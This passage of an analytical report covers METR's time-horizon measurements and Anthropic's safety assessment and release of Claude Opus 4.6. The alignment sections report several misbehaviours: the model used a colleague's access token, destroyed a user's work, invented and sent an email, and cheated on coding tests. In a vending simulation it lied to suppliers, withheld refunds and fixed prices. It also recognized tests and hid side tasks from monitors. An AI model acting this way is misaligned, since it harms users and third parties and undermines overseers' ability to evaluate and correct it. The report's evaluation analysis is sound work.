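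Cotra also questioned whether the measure makes sense at that length. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a team can split a project of several months into parts. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. Sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler together, but this is a favourable example because the specification was unusually precise. Cotra doubts that most large projects divide so cleanly. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need.

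### The end of the suite

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, a test needs enough tasks around that length and longer, and METR's suite had very few. The version released in January had 31 tasks of more than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). None was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limits of 66 and 98 hours for Opus 4.6 come from extending the curve beyond the data.

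METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Other critics argued that the suite could no longer separate models that users found plainly different, and that the chart hid this by cutting off the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval. METR had tried running models in Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference, so these critics were mistaken in suspecting that it underrated models by not using those harnesses.

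The critics proposed adding more long tasks, but these are hard to make. METR had already spent several researcher-years collecting human completion times, and few jobs of more than 16 hours are self-contained. METR and the research institute Epoch AI built one set of longer tasks, MirrorCode, in which an agent must reimplement an existing program. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. But models had partly saturated MirrorCode before it was finished, and its tasks are less typical of software work than METR's usual ones.

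On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. It listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. When Metavert checked the page on 6 October, METR had logged no update since May.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from the replacement suite on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The slowdown that some had predicted for 2026 had not yet appeared.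 A working week is close to the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her 100 hours, though the change of suite makes the comparison loose.

The models did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

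How well the time horizons apply to ordinary work is still disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one Naam found at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The projected horizons were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured by METR, so the extrapolation may account for some of the gap. Still, shorter horizons on ordinary work are consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

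METR has also begun to measure AI's effect on research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence at the company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can check much less of this assessment than of the time horizons, for which METR publishes its data and code. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

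## The safety findings and the decision to release

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to defined levels of dangerous capability. It applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against theft of the model and its misuse, chiefly for biological weapons. It concluded that the model had crossed neither of the next two thresholds. A model crosses CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. It crosses AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In the system card, Anthropic called its finding on AI R&D-4 "more tenuous than for any previous model".

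### Who decided, and what depended on it

Three teams at Anthropic tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report. One team covers biology, one covers cybersecurity, and a new one, Takeoff Intel, covers autonomy. A fourth team, Alignment Stress Testing, then criticized the report. The company also consulted outside experts and gave two government institutes early access. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the final decision to release the model.

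The teams tested several versions from different points in training, including some without safety training, and counted the highest score any version reached. This makes it less likely that Anthropic underestimated the model because one version happened to do badly.

Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have had smaller consequences than the debate about it suggests. For a model that crosses it, the RSP requires ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic has identified the main risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6, the *Sabotage Risk Report*, on 10 February, five days after the release. The finding on AI R&D-4 therefore matters less for what Anthropic did with this model than as a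 sign of whether the company could recognize a model that had crossed the threshold.

The weapons finding was uncertain too. Anthropic's automated biology tests for CBRN-4 were largely saturated, so trials with people mattered more. In one trial, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and its users made slightly more critical errors. Mowshowitz suspected the model was holding back, because it had improved so much on ordinary biology tests. Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and found no explicit case of this, but acknowledged that the check could miss a subtle one.

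### The tests that no longer ruled anything out

A model that can't do a junior researcher's individual tasks can't do the whole job, so failing a rule-out test is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that it has reached the threshold, because the job also involves choosing problems, working for weeks without supervision and dealing with colleagues. Once a model passes, the company has to find other evidence to judge whether the model is below the threshold.

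Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests that Anthropic had built for AI R&D-4:

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed up a kernel | 100× | 190× |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Build a harness that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 22.0 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
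| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |
| Small research projects, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.612 |

Anthropic ran each test 30 times and in most cases reports the best result, so the figures show what the model could do rather than what it usually did. The company says forecasting was the only test in the first suite on which the model scored below the threshold, but its score on the compiler test was also below the threshold.

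The kernel result drew the most attention. A kernel here is a small routine that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip, and the task is to make it run faster. Anthropic estimates that a fourfold speedup represents about one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup about eight hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with the standard harness and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that its tools were limiting performance more than the model was. If so, testing with the standard harness can't establish how close a model is to the threshold, because someone may build a better harness after the release.

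The model narrowly failed a test for a lower threshold. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, and the pass mark was 22.5. OpenAI audited that benchmark and found faulty tests in many of the problems that models struggled with, so the failure may be weak evidence about the model's ability.

Anthropic looked at how its own staff used Claude Code and found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is direct evidence of a gap and may be the best evidence for the rule-out, but Anthropic gives it only a few lines, with no count or examples.

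### The survey of 16 staff

With the tests saturated, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, given three months of improvements to its harness and tools, and to say yes if they thought this more than 50% likely. Eleven said it was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

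Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers. Several had given other answers that didn't fit with this. Some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, for example, or said that it barely improved their own productivity. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's headline result was that 0 of 16 participants believed such a replacement was possible.

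Anthropic had good reason to follow up on the inconsistent answers, but it doesn't report following up with the 11 people who had said no. If it contacted only the other five, the follow-up could only lower the count. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that "0 of 16" somewhat overstates the result and that the follow-up might have put pressure on people to change their answers. METR could not tell how much this mattered without a fuller description of how Anthropic conducted the follow-up. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic writes that some respondents felt Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with a powerful enough harness, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero.

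Mowshowitz objected to the question as well. If all 16 people had put the chance at 30%, they would all have answered no, and the result would still have been zero. A threshold meant to catch a dangerous capability requires confidence that the model is below it, and a 30% chance is far too high for that. He also asked how many positive answers would have changed the decision. Anthropic had set no number in advance. It expected a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of its research areas, so even the original five might not have been enough.

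The choice of respondents probably lowered the count too. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude, while this one deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it conceded that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. The sample of sixteen was also small. Even if it had been random and nobody had changed an answer, a count of zero would be compatible with up to about 17% of staff holding the opposite view.

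The respondents also estimated how much the model raised their productivity. The median was 100%, or a doubling of output, and answers ranged from 30% to 700%. The mean was 152%, but if only one person answered 700%, leaving that answer out lowers it to about 115%. These estimates rely on people's guesses about how much they would have done without the model, and Anthropic didn't check them against measured output. Even a doubling of a researcher's output wouldn't show that the model could do the job alone.

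The written comments are more informative. Staff said the model sometimes finished a week-long junior-level task in less than a day with some guidance. They also said it lacked taste, missed consequences of its changes that tests didn't cover, and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. These weaknesses fit the other evidence that Opus 4.6 was strongest where a program could check its work.

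### How the model behaved

Anthropic also tested alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developer and users intend. In its main test, another AI model ran about 2,400 conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a Claude model scored them. Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to Opus 4.5's, and it refused harmless requests less often than other recent Claude models.

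The clearest problem was that Opus 4.6 took risky steps nobody had asked for. During internal use, a staff member asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The model wasn't logged in, and instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system for an access token and used one it knew belonged to someone else. In another case, it used a setting whose name included "DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED". It also once destroyed a user's existing changes while working on a code repository.

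These are individual incidents from heavy use, and Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 in broader coding tests. Across more than 100 realistic scenarios, it was more careful about destructive commands. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it cheated 50% of the time, compared with 55% for Opus 4.5. When the models were instructed not to cheat, the rates were 23% and 35%. While measuring time horizons, however, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five for Opus 4.5, though METR had changed its infrastructure and detection method in between.

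Instructions were less effective at curbing overeagerness when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. When it was asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes made one up and sent it. It continued to take unrequested actions like this even when the prompt discouraged them. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's main alignment measures didn't cover overeagerness, the one trait that had clearly become worse.

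Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6, when instructed to, was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed. Anthropic called this concerning but not serious enough to undermine its other conclusions.

### Profit at any price

The most vivid example of bad behaviour came from an outside test, Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, against a previous best of $5,478. It negotiated well and checked its own notes to see which suppliers had been reliable.

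It also lied to several suppliers, promising to buy only from them in return for lower prices while it kept buying from others. It told a customer that a refund was coming, then reasoned that "every dollar counts" and didn't pay. In a version with several competing models, it organized an agreement to fix prices at $2.50 for snacks and soda and $3.00 for water. When competitors asked it to recommend suppliers, it sent them to scammers.

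The prompt encouraged some of this. It told the model that only its bank balance counted and that it should "do what it takes to maximize profits". The model also sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. Sam Bowman of Anthropic concluded, "If you ask it to be ruthless, it might be ruthless." Anthropic wasn't certain how much the wording contributed, and advised developers to be more careful with such prompts than they had been with earlier models. That advice is sensible, but the experiment can't show whether the model would do the same in a real business, where its lies would hurt someone.

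### Testing a model that recognizes tests

If a model can tell when someone is testing it, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. But the model was better than Opus 4.5 at recognizing tests and less likely to mention that it might be in one. It mentioned this in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. It recognized a single test conversation as a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%.

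Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received different early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment, but remarks about being tested appeared so often in the model's output that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. It declined to give a formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. Apollo and the UK institute used different scenarios, which may explain why Apollo saw such remarks often and the institute saw them rarely.

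Anthropic tried to measure how awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour by suppressing its internal representations of being in a test. Misbehaviour rose modestly, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful instructions. The published scores therefore probably overstate how well the model behaves, but not by a large amount.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated the model, analyse the results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the measurement of its capabilities, and that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand. It considered the risk insignificant in this case because it thought its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.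 The second reason is partly circular if Opus 4.6 also worked on the alignment tests, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

### METR's verdict on the sabotage risk

The *Sabotage Risk Report* covers the risk that the model might tamper with an organization's work on its own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It does not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible".

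METR agreed after reading an unredacted copy and asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions. But it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident by the time of the review. Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence on 5 February.

METR had two main objections. First, it thought the alignment evidence was weaker than Anthropic claimed. The model could probably recognize many of the artificial scenarios, and METR took known faults, such as cheating, as a sign that there might be others nobody had found. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. Second, METR wanted better evidence of what the model could not do, since a small staff survey would not reliably catch a dangerous new capability. It believed that tests that could provide this evidence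 were still feasible, so Anthropic may have had an alternative to asking its staff.

The review wasn't fully independent. Anthropic could veto its publication, though METR reports that the only change to the review was to the wording of one minor point. Anthropic revised its own report in response to the criticism, and METR then withdrew two of its significant objections.

### The right decision by a failing process

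Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but he had no confidence that the same procedures would reveal a reason to stop a more dangerous model. In his view, the company had responded to saturated tests by relying on impressions, and outside testers had only days for work that needed much longer. He also called Anthropic's disclosures far more detailed than its competitors'. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, gave the company similar credit but wrote that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority.

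Mowshowitz reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown reached much the same conclusion from the system card. Brown considered the model fine to release and praised Anthropic's honesty, but couldn't be confident that it would handle future releases responsibly. Brown works for a competitor, and Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI's own procedures had similar and worse problems, but neither point refutes the criticism.

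Drake Thomas, who works on Anthropic's system cards, replied that the survey data were meaningful and that nobody had pressured the respondents. He agreed that these methods would not be adequate in future. His assurance is some evidence, since he was close to the process, but outsiders can't check it without the unpublished details of the follow-up.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned the release, arguing that relying on the survey went against the spirit of the original RSP and that keeping to the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development. Chris Painter of METR doubted that a pause by one company would achieve much unless governments stepped in or nearly all developers did the same. He also noted that developers could no longer easily rule out the danger, and asked whether society would wait to act until someone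 had proved it from start to finish.

### What changed for later models

Anthropic said that it would drop the first suite of research tests, which included the kernel and compiler tasks, and that its judgments might have to rely more on experts. Because Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for each stronger frontier model, compliance with the RSP no longer depended on a borderline judgment about AI R&D-4.

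Anthropic's company-wide risk report of February 2026 covered Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report still relied mainly on the same 16 people, whose survey responses had replaced the earlier tests.
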